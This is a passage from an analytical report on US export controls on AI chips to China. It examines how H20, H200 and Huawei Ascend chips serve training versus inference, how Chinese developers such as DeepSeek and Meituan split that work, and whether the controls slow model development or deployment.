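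Few H200s have reached mainland China, although Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne.

The Chinese government decides separately which chips may enter the country. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that it had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne, China restricts these imports to depend less on American technology, even though its companies need more computing power.

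Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned in November, gave no reason for ending the shipments. She told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided among the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that comes to $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. The reported sales can therefore account for only a small part of the stock. Either Nvidia recorded most of its sales of the Hong Kong chips at another time or not at all, or the estimate of the stock is too high.

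According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that operate together count as one. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

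About 760 H200s or 200 B300s reach the new limit. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been almost three times the limit. The limit again counts only arithmetic. The 760 H200s have 2.3 times the memory bandwidth of the 200 B300s, so a Chinese customer that mostly needs decode can get more without a licence by renting the older H200s. The advantage shrinks or disappears for models too large for one server, which run much better on racks of B300s.

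### How far designers can go within the rules

Nvidia's chips for China are a few products chosen by one company. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied what the rules allow more systematically. They identified which parts of a chip's design are constrained by the limits on TPP, link bandwidth and performance density, then searched through compliant designs and estimated how well each would run a language model.

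The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. The larger gain in decode is expected, because the rules cap arithmetic speed but let designers increase memory bandwidth.

Ning and Wentzlaff also studied how well a rule's measure predicts a chip's performance. When they combined existing measures with limits on architectural features, the range of possible performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical arithmetic speed alone. A government that wants to slow decode would do better to limit the chip features that decode depends on.

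They suggest using the same approach to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. The current rules partly rely on how a company markets a chip. A rule could instead describe a design that runs games well but is inherently poor at AI, which would avoid some of the damage to the gaming market that Drexel described. Their study covers inference on mostly hypothetical chips, so it cannot show how such designs would perform in large pretraining clusters.

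### A limit on memory bandwidth

In April 2025 IFP proposed two ways to bring inference chips under the rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip that carries HBM of a type already controlled when sold separately. This would be simple, because the thresholds already exist, but hard to adjust. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth as a third measure, alongside TPP and performance density, and update its threshold as chips improve.

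The January 2026 rule caps memory bandwidth, but the cap is a third higher than the H200's bandwidth. IFP asked for a cap low enough to block the H20.

The main difficulty with a limit per chip is that it restricts inference less than it restricts pretraining. An operator that cannot buy a chip with 4 TB per second can often buy two with 2 TB per second and use each to serve different users, as long as each chip is fast enough for its users. The limit would make inference more expensive, but only a cap on the number of chips would restrict the total amount of inference.

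A limit defined like the one in the January rule would also miss some chips because it counts only DRAM bandwidth. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary graphics memory. Groq's cards keep the model in memory on the processor itself and read that memory ten times as fast as a B300 reads its HBM. Their DRAM bandwidth is zero, so BIS would need another measure to cover them.

### Thresholds tied to Chinese chips

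The SCALE Act, a proposed US law, would tie the thresholds to what China can make. The idea is that selling chips no better than Huawei's gives China little it doesn't already have, while American companies keep some of the Chinese market. The thresholds would rise as Chinese chips improved, so BIS would not have to rewrite its rules for each generation of chips.

The Ascend 910C has the highest TPP of the Huawei chips compared so far, at about 12,000. A threshold at that level would block the H200, but the H20 would pass easily. The H20 would also pass a threshold set at the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, because both chips read 4 TB per second.

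This comparison ignores quantity. Huawei can design a chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, but it cannot get enough HBM to make as many as Chinese companies want. The single order for 1.3 million H20s was almost as large as the 1.5 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to IFP, US law treats a foreign product as making an export control pointless only if it is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities, and the Ascend 910C did not meet the second condition. A threshold based on the best Chinese chip would therefore work better with a limit on how many chips can be exported.

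Officials would also have to decide how good Chinese chips are, since Huawei's 910C performed below its datasheet specifications in DeepSeek's tests. A threshold based on the datasheet would let through stronger chips than one based on the tests, and Huawei could raise the threshold further by announcing ambitious specifications.

### Limits on the network

Scher and Thiergart proposed restricting the network instead of the chips by capping the bandwidth in and out of groups of 128 chips. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's software, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

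This cap differs from the October 2022 limit, which applied to each chip's links. Slower links inside a group also hurt inference on large mixture-of-experts models, whereas a group of 128 chips could contain a whole 72-chip Nvidia rack. Some inference would still suffer, because in the CloudMatrix tests Huawei spread one copy of DeepSeek-R1's experts over 160 chips for decode, more than one group could hold. A cap that lets through only text would also stop operators from sending KV caches from prefill chips in one group to decode chips in another.

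Low-communication training and reinforcement learning both weaken the idea, because they send so little data out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that distributed training may require inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The plan also assumes that countries have agreed to inspections. Export rules give the United States no right to put monitors in a Chinese data centre, and IAPS considers it nearly impossible to verify how chips are used there. The cap would be easier to apply where Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. BIS could make the cap a condition of the licences those data centres now need, and allow more inference there than the 12 million TPP limit does.

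## Which chips Chinese developers use for which work

If weaker chips lose less performance in inference than in training, a Chinese company short of advanced chips should keep its Nvidia chips for training and move inference to Chinese chips first. DeepSeek has mostly done this. But Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan have pretrained large models on Chinese chips, and Tencent probably pretrained one on H20s, the Nvidia chips best suited to inference.

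The table lists the main cases. The evidence is uneven, since some of it comes from the companies and some from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

| Developer and model | Work | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | training, failed | Huawei Ascends | unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek's next major model, late 2025 | development | several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwells | six unnamed people |
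| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2026 | inference | Ascend 950 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia | inference, planned | at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek V5, 2027 | training, planned | Ascend 950 | unnamed sources |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, 2026 | probably inference | hundreds of thousands of new Huawei chips, on order | five unnamed people |
| Tencent Hunyuan-Large | pretraining | probably Nvidia H20s | IFP, from Tencent's software |
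| Huawei Pangu Ultra, 2025 | pretraining | 8,192 Ascends | Huawei |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | pretraining | about 6,000 Ascends | Huawei |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0, 2026 | pretraining and inference | 50,000 Chinese chips, probably Ascends | Meituan |
| Zhipu's GLM series, 2026 | training | Chinese chips in a data centre planned for about 1 gigawatt | press report |

### DeepSeek's failed training run

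After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers helping on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*.

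This is the best single piece of evidence for the expected pattern, because one company, under the same official pressure, found the same make of chip good enough for inference but not for training. It does not show why, since faulty chips, immature software or slow links could each stop a training run.

In June, The Information had given a different reason for R2's delay. It reported that DeepSeek's founder was dissatisfied with the model's performance and that US restrictions had made H20s scarce (summarised in TechNode, 2025). The two accounts are compatible, since a shortage of H20s would be a good reason to try Ascends.

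The shortage also affected people running R1, many of them on H20s. SemiAnalysis wrote that Western hardware, rather than Chinese chips, still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens in mid-2025.

TechNode also says that DeepSeek trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, including 30,000 H20s. That matches SemiAnalysis' estimate of all the chips DeepSeek and its parent company owned, so 50,000 is probably the size of the whole fleet, not the number used in one training run. H20s would still have suited part of R1's training, because DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning.

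Two weeks after the failure became public, The Information reported that DeepSeek would still train some of its models on Huawei's chips, following government pressure. These may have been smaller models than R2.

### How DeepSeek trained V4 and how it serves it

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, but the results were not good enough, so it switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training.

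V4 is small enough to make this plausible. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That pretraining would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3 needed. If each GB300 does 1,100 TFLOP/s of useful work, as in Cunningham's estimate, a cluster of 3,000 could have finished in 34 days, and a cluster that size is small enough to smuggle in.

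The technical report also suggests that DeepSeek worked mainly with Nvidia hardware. Its engineers checked their programs against hand-written versions for Nvidia's CUDA. They tested one program on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It sends tokens between experts while the chips compute, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as doing the two separately. DeepSeek published the CUDA version.

According to the report, this program can hide the communication entirely on V4-Pro if a chip has at least 1 GB per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. Huawei's 910C, which reaches up to 800 TFLOP/s in FP16, would need about 130 GB per second, and Huawei's newer Unified Bus connection provides at least twice that. The PCIe 4.0 connection that Huawei used earlier would be too slow. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's NVLink at over ten times the speed of that connection, which would therefore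 carry less than 45 GB per second in each direction. If DeepSeek's Ascends had the older links in 2025, those links alone could have held up the training of R2.

DeepSeek prepared to run inference on Chinese chips well before it used them heavily. In August 2025 it released V3.1 in a number format that it said suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). When V4 came out in April 2026, it could run on Huawei's newest chips, but there were too few of them. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited its V4-Pro service, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026). DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year.

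TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December, Ascend 950s were handling substantial traffic for the smaller model, V4.1 Flash. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 input tokens. Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token. Each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, roughly four times as fast as companies typically served R1 on OpenRouter.

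This is an easy case for an Ascend. Most of the input was already in the KV cache, so the chips had little prefill to do. The original V4-Flash could also fit on two 950DTs, since its 284 billion parameters take up about 142 GB at 4 bits each, while V4-Pro would need at least six. The sample gives no replacement ratio because it measures speed per user, which doesn't show how many chips the service used.

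### The 160,000-chip data centre

DeepSeek plans to use far more Ascend chips than it does now. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia that would eventually draw about a gigawatt. DeepSeek wanted the chips for inference and had no plans to train on them. Delivery depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and 华侨网 writes that it could take more than a year.

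The plan is for ten times the allocation of Huawei chips that Liang described to investors in July. By Cunningham's ratios, 160,000 950DTs would do the inference work of 48,000 to 55,000 GB300s but the training work of only 16,000 to 20,000, so they would replace about three times as many GB300s in inference as in training.

The cluster would be large enough for training, however. At the 113 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip in Cunningham's example, it could do V4-Pro's pretraining in about six days. The frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take almost eleven months. Neither estimate includes the extra time lost to failures in such a large cluster.

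In November, two months after the Bloomberg report, DeepSeek's training plan seemed to change. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (summarised in English in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The main training hardware would reportedly be the Ascend 950 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips more closely than a customer usually would (Hess, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, 2026).

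The two reports need not conflict, because DeepSeek could train V5 on Ascends other than those in Inner Mongolia, or it could have changed its plans. If it does train V5 on Ascends, its division of labour will have lasted about two years.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's newest chips to prepare for the launch of DeepSeek's V4 model, according to five people who spoke to The Information (ARY News' *DeepSeek's V4 model will run on Huawei chips, The Information reports*). The companies probably wanted the chips to serve V4 to their own customers.

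All three companies also buy Nvidia chips when they can, as their large H20 order in 2025 showed. If they take every chip on offer, the type of work has little effect on what they buy, though it may still affect which jobs they assign to which chips.

Tencent is the clearest case of a developer using an inference chip for pretraining, based on IFP's evidence about its Hunyuan-Large model. At 35 percent of peak speed, 5,000 H20s would need about five months to train that model, compared with about 23 days for 5,000 H800s. If Tencent did use H20s, it could accept this poor replacement ratio because the model was of moderate size and needed thousands of chips rather than a million.

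### Models pretrained on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained its own models on Ascends for years. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that the company pretrained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascends. The pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's. Huawei's researchers report that the model's results are competitive with those of DeepSeek-R1, which has far more parameters in total.

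A dense model is easier to train than a mixture of experts, because its chips don't have to send tokens between experts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei then trained a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its engineers raised the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into useful work from 18.9 to 30 percent, close to the 35 percent that DeepSeek reached with V3. Huawei sells these chips and has an incentive to present them favorably, but its engineers also know them better than any customer's engineers do.

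Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is therefore better evidence, since Meituan had to work with someone else's chips. When it came out in June 2026, it was the largest model any company had reported training on Chinese chips (Shen (2026), *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Like V4-Pro, it has 1.6 trillion parameters, and it activates about 48 billion per token. Meituan says it did everything from pretraining to inference on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. It does not name their maker, but the news site DoNews mentions that Meituan's engineers worked on errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips (杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*).

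According to the same article, Meituan's engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent, partly by letting the cluster change size during training, and raised utilization 1.5-fold. In steady operation, the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day, so the 30 trillion tokens of pretraining would have taken about a month.

Processing a trillion tokens a day, at six operations per active parameter for each token, takes 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day, or about 67 TFLOP/s for each of Meituan's 50,000 chips. DeepSeek's H800s each did about 350 TFLOP/s when training V3, so one H800 did roughly the work of five of Meituan's chips. The true ratio may be lower, because Meituan processed "more than" a trillion tokens a day and may not have used every chip at once.

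Even so, Meituan pretrained a model of V4-Pro's size in a reasonable time, though at the same speed its cluster would need almost five years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering, Meituan reports a score of 59.5 for LongCat-2.0, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was a good result for a model trained without Nvidia chips, but one benchmark is weak evidence of overall quality.

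Less is public about Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. According to 华侨网, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Zhipu had built a data centre with Chinese chips and a planned power capacity of about one gigawatt. Part of it was already training GLM models. Once full, the site would be large enough for much bigger training runs than Meituan's.

A team in Shenzhen has also trained V4-Pro further on Ascends, after DeepSeek pretrained it. The city's government says the work used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). *SLAI T-Rex* (AI Training Platform Team, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) probably describes the same project. The researchers taught the model to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport, and raised its average score from 70.2 to 77.3 percent.

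In their report, the 910Cs ran at 11.7 percent of their peak arithmetic speed with the publicly available training recipe. After the team rewrote much of the software, they reached 34.2 percent, about the same share as DeepSeek's H800s. If the team measured this against FP16 speed, each 910C did about 260 TFLOP/s, so 1.3 of them would match one H800. That ratio is far better than Meituan's, though the team's cluster was a fiftieth of the size.

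### Nvidia chips outside China

A Chinese company can also keep training on Nvidia chips by renting time on them in another country. This was legal if a foreign company owned the chips, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. Even foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms may not legally buy an H100, according to Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress in 2025.

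ByteDance is probably the largest renter. If its biggest rented cluster reached the 250,000 B300-equivalents that Grunewald thought possible, and each chip did 1,100 TFLOP/s of useful work, the cluster could finish the frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. No developer has described a cluster of Chinese chips with close to that much computing power.

Renting chips abroad suits training better than inference in one respect. No user is waiting for an answer during a training run, so distance from Chinese users does not matter. A company can train a model in Malaysia, copy the finished parameters to China and serve users there with Ascend chips. But rented chips can also serve a company's customers outside China, and a cluster's size is not enough to tell whether it is used for training or inference.

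The November 2026 rule makes the legal position much worse. A cluster of 250,000 B300s, at 60,000 TPP each, totals 15 billion TPP, which is 1,250 times the new limit. The first real test will come in February 2027, when the grace period for existing sites ends.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips explains some of these choices, but not the division between training and inference, since officials wanted DeepSeek to train on Ascends and it went back to Nvidia. The pressure does help explain why inference moved to Chinese chips. According to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), DeepSeek's reported failure with Ascends came to light within days of a warning from Beijing against buying H20s. The government later held back most H200s too, so companies that wanted more chips to serve their users often had to take Huawei's.

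Software is a stronger alternative to the hardware explanation. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in inference but struggle with training, which is far more complex. Inference needs only the forward pass, so engineers have fewer programs to rewrite. In the Shenzhen team's tests, one of the slowest programs on the Ascends was the backward pass of V4's attention. V4's attention programs took about a quarter of computing time and left the chips' arithmetic units largely idle, because the chips spent most of that time fetching scattered data. Exchanging tokens between experts, which depends on the fast links, took only 7.6 percent of total time.

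If software is the main obstacle, training should move to Ascends as the programs improve, even without better chips. The Shenzhen result supports this, since the team nearly tripled the useful work it got from the same hardware. DeepSeek's release of its inference code will help other companies serve models on Ascends, but they will still need their own training programs.

Publicity affects the evidence about which chips developers use more than it affects their choices. A company that trains on Chinese chips can announce it and expect praise. After DeepSeek published its Ascend code, state media celebrated the release and shares in companies linked to Huawei's chips rose, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). The announcement was not the only cause, since two of those shares had already hit the daily limit on each of the four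 previous trading days. A company that trains on smuggled chips has good reason to hide it, a point Allen makes about DeepSeek and the H100, which was never legal to sell in China. Public lists of models trained on Chinese chips are therefore probably more complete than lists of models trained on banned ones.

Scarcity best explains why some developers train on Chinese chips instead. 王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that Meituan began adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, when the best foreign chips were hard to get. Huawei has been under US sanctions for longer and has its own chips to sell. DeepSeek reportedly had several thousand Nvidia Blackwells and trained on them. Developers with enough Nvidia chips for a training run seem to prefer them, and those without have shown that they can pretrain a large model on Chinese chips by using several times as many.

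## Whether the controls slow development more than deployment

Chinese developers have pretrained large models by using several times as many weaker chips, so the controls have not stopped development. Some analysts say the controls have slowed the development of new models, some say they have slowed the deployment of finished ones, and others say no rule can slow one without the other. These views lead to different predictions about Chinese services, prices and models, and many of the predictions can be checked against the events of 2026.

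### The argument that they slow development

The controls would slow development more than deployment if developers need the restricted chips to pretrain a frontier model and Chinese companies can get plenty of other chips that run models well. As evidence that they can get such chips, Somala, who had worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed in 2025 to Huawei's Ascends, the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had stockpiled, and idle data centres, besides the H20. In 2023 so many Chinese companies bought GPUs to build language models that people called it the "Hundred Model War". Many later gave up, and some of their "10,000-GPU clusters" were really scattered groups of chips. Such groups are of little use for pretraining a frontier model, but each can run models for its own users.

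Somala thought this made the controls badly aimed. He expected inference to become a main source of progress, through reasoning models, agents and automated research, so a policy aimed at pretraining would slow China less and less. He wanted the United States to ban the H20 quickly, because chips that arrive before a ban stay in use after it. He estimated that controls take one to two years to have their full effect, or longer for inference hardware, which becomes outdated more slowly. He also wanted Washington to weigh each open release of a strong American model, because an open model lets Chinese companies skip pretraining, the step they find hardest.

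Some of his evidence has not held up. He wrote that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of a current chip's inference performance. On DeepSeek-R1, an H200 delivered 14 to 18 percent of the performance of a GB300 in a rack. He also calculated that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. The efficiency figure is based on R1 costing about 27 times less to use than OpenAI's o1, but such comparisons usually use prices, which include OpenAI's profit. DeepSeek had also published its methods, and *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that developers outside China would adopt them and build larger models.

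The best reply to Somala's case is that chips good at running models can replace advanced ones only if a company can get enough of them. The case deals more with the quality of China's inference chips than with how many users they could serve.

### The argument that they slow deployment

The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argued the opposite on ChinaTalk in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. A training run needs a limited number of chips for a limited time, and a determined company can stockpile, smuggle or rent that many. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes far more chips, every day. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power for deployment, even before reasoning models. Controls should therefore affect a country's overall use of AI more than any single training run.

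Deployment can require far more chips than training. Cunningham estimates that pretraining a model of Kimi K3's size would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days. In June 2026, Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day, according to 虎嗅's *KIMI之殇* (2026). Cunningham also estimates that each Ascend would process 190 to 300 million tokens a day, so that traffic would need 1.7 to 2.6 million chips, or 60 to 100 times as many as the training run. The real number is probably lower, because many of those tokens come from smaller models that need less computing. Even at a tenth of the estimate, deployment would need several times as many chips as the training run.

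Heim and Huang add that the effect on national security depends on how AI is used. A government that wants to watch a whole population with AI needs a lot of inference, so a shortage of chips would hold it back, but a single user with one harmful request needs almost none.

The counterargument is that training runs keep growing. McGuire writes that the computing power used in a frontier run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If Chinese developers followed that trend on the same chips, a run that takes 27,000 chips now would take 113,000 a year later and 476,000 the year after. The frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would already take about 570,000 950DTs for 90 days. Heim and Huang accept this point. They expected the controls to affect Chinese frontier models significantly once a run needed 100,000 chips.

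A developer uses far more computing power than its final training run needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4 percent of the chips that it and its parent company were thought to own. Trial runs, failed runs and generating synthetic data take up much of the rest, and a company cannot easily smuggle or rent enough chips for all of this work.

### The argument that the two cannot be separated

Other arguments start from the fact that a company uses the same chips and money for development and deployment. A chip that serves customers during the day can generate training rollouts at night. Income from customers pays for the next model, and the finished model generates training data for its successor. If this is right, a rule that restricts either development or deployment will also slow the other, and there is no stable answer to which one the controls slow more.

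Chinese companies have behaved as if they had one pool of chips for both training and inference. During the Spring Festival holiday in early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential operations across its departments to free computing power for its models, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). According to Huxiu (虎嗅), research and inference at Moonshot compete for the same resources, so each successful model becomes an expensive burden.

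The evidence about money is weaker. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that answering text questions earns Chinese companies little at home. Foreign customers provide a growing share of their revenue. Companies can also raise money from investors. In July, the Chinese developer MiniMax was raising about $2 billion through shares and convertible bonds to spend on infrastructure and model development, according to *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026). DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues.

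Lost income slows development only if money is scarcer than chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tencent's spending on AI infrastructure fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026). By 2026 money was becoming a limit as well. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan in cash left after expenses and investment in 2025, but a shortfall of 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group puts the whole Chinese build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American one.

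The best objection is that the chips are not interchangeable. An H20 is poor at pretraining, so a company that uses its H20s to serve customers gives up little training capacity. If each chip is much better suited to one of these jobs than to the other, a company can expand its services without slowing its research.

The table shows what each argument predicts.

| What to look for | If the controls mainly slow development | If they mainly slow deployment | If the two cannot be separated |
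|---|---|---|---|
| AI services in China | cheap and plentiful | rationed | rationed, with training and service competing for chips |
| Distance behind US models | grows as American clusters grow | roughly steady | grows once services run short of chips |
| Loss of rented chips abroad | new models come late | little delay, since a company can find enough chips for one run elsewhere | new models come late and service gets worse |

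### A company with 50,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese company owns 10,000 H800s and 40,000 H20s and cannot buy more. Each H800 can serve 200 users and each H20 can serve 100, which fits the tests on maths problems, where one H800 was worth 1.5 to 2.4 H20s. In pretraining, an H800 does 350 TFLOP/s of useful work, as in DeepSeek's V3 run, which is 6.7 times the H20's 52. The company has 5 million users and wants to pretrain a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

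The 40,000 H20s and 5,000 of the H800s can together serve all 5 million users, while the other 5,000 H800s finish the training run in 64 days. To finish in half the time, the company has to put all its H800s on training and turn away a million users.

| Situation | H800s used for training | Users who want service | Users served | Length of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | 5,000 | 5 million | 5 million | 64 days |
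| Ordinary demand, hurried run | 10,000 | 5 million | 4 million | 32 days |
| Demand doubles, training continues | 5,000 | 10 million | 5 million | 64 days |
| Demand doubles, most training chips switch to service | 1,000 | 10 million | 5.8 million | 321 days |
| Demand doubles, training stops | 0 | 10 million | 6 million | never finishes |

If the company trained on H20s instead of the 5,000 H800s, it would need 33,500 of them and lose the capacity to serve 3.35 million users, compared with 1 million if it trained on the H800s. It should therefore keep the H800s for training for as long as it can.

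When demand doubles, the company turns away 5 million people if it keeps training its new model and 4 million if it stops. To serve everyone and keep training, it would need another 50,000 H20s, more than it already owns, while another 5,000 H800s would halve the length of the training run. This supports Heim and Huang, because a shortage of chips hurts the service much more than the training run.

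But the training run now means giving up revenue from users. At $10 a month each, the million users whom the 5,000 H800s could have served would have paid about $21 million over the 64 days, enough to buy 1,750 H20s at the price IFP calculated, if the company could get them. The more people are waiting for service, the harder it is for managers to keep good chips on research.

The result also depends on how people use the model. When a model played a game over many turns, one H800 matched up to 5.7 H20s, close to the ratio of 6.7 in pretraining. If most users ran agents like that, H20s would have almost no relative advantage in serving users, and the company would lose about the same number of users whichever chips it chose for training.

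### Rationing and prices in 2026

Chinese AI companies turned customers away for much of 2026. Caixin Global reports that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, cut sales of its coding subscription in January to 20 percent of their earlier level. It raised prices in February and March, and refunded subscribers on 13 April. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. MiniMax's and Moonshot's APIs were overloaded or stopped working. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April, and its premium package often sold out. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival to free up chips.

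Moonshot is the clearest case. In July it released Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models in the world, and within days it stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). With the same access to chips, the company could build a near-frontier model but could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. This is what Heim and Huang's argument predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that China has plenty of chips for inference.

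The shortage extended beyond China. In April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, use their subscriptions with outside agent tools, partly because these used so many tokens, Caixin Global reports. Rented H100s were sold out around the world. Some Chinese rationing would therefore have happened without export controls, so the rationing does not show how much the controls added.

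Prices are harder to interpret, since one would expect them to rise if chips were so scarce. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were still cutting prices in June to win customers. In August, the leading developers were reportedly introducing higher prices, according to *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026). But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by November some companies had cut the price of using their models in outside software by as much as 99 percent within six months.

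When Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it cut API prices from 20 yuan to 13 per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 per million output tokens. But subscribers complained that a few complex tasks used up their monthly allowance. One developer compared two accounts on the 699-yuan plan and found that the old version of the plan gave 1.94 times as much usage as the new one, measured at API prices (虎嗅). The test covered only 49 requests, but it suggests that Moonshot was cutting the price per token to compete while limiting how many tokens each subscriber could use.

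Some Chinese companies have also begun to charge different prices at busy and quiet times, according to Zhou, which moves work into hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Competition and more efficient models push prices down even when chips are short, so allowances and closed subscriptions are better evidence of scarcity than prices.

### Supply and demand

Demand for AI computing power in China rose 417 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose 128 percent, according to figures from the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology cited in Caixin Global's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). The ratio of demand to supply was therefore about 2.3 times what it had been a year earlier.

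Epoch AI's estimates imply that the same ratio almost triples each year worldwide, so it rose no faster in China, though the two estimates measure demand in different ways. Supply is growing more slowly in China than worldwide, where Epoch AI expects it to grow 3.4-fold a year, as one would expect if the controls were limiting the total number of chips.

Huawei cannot close that gap soon. McGuire assumed it would make a million AI chips in 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, and calculated that this would give it less than 3 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces. If Huawei made twice as many, it would still have only about 4 percent, falling to 2 percent in 2027. By his estimate, even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. These figures measure arithmetic performance, and Huawei would do somewhat better on memory bandwidth.

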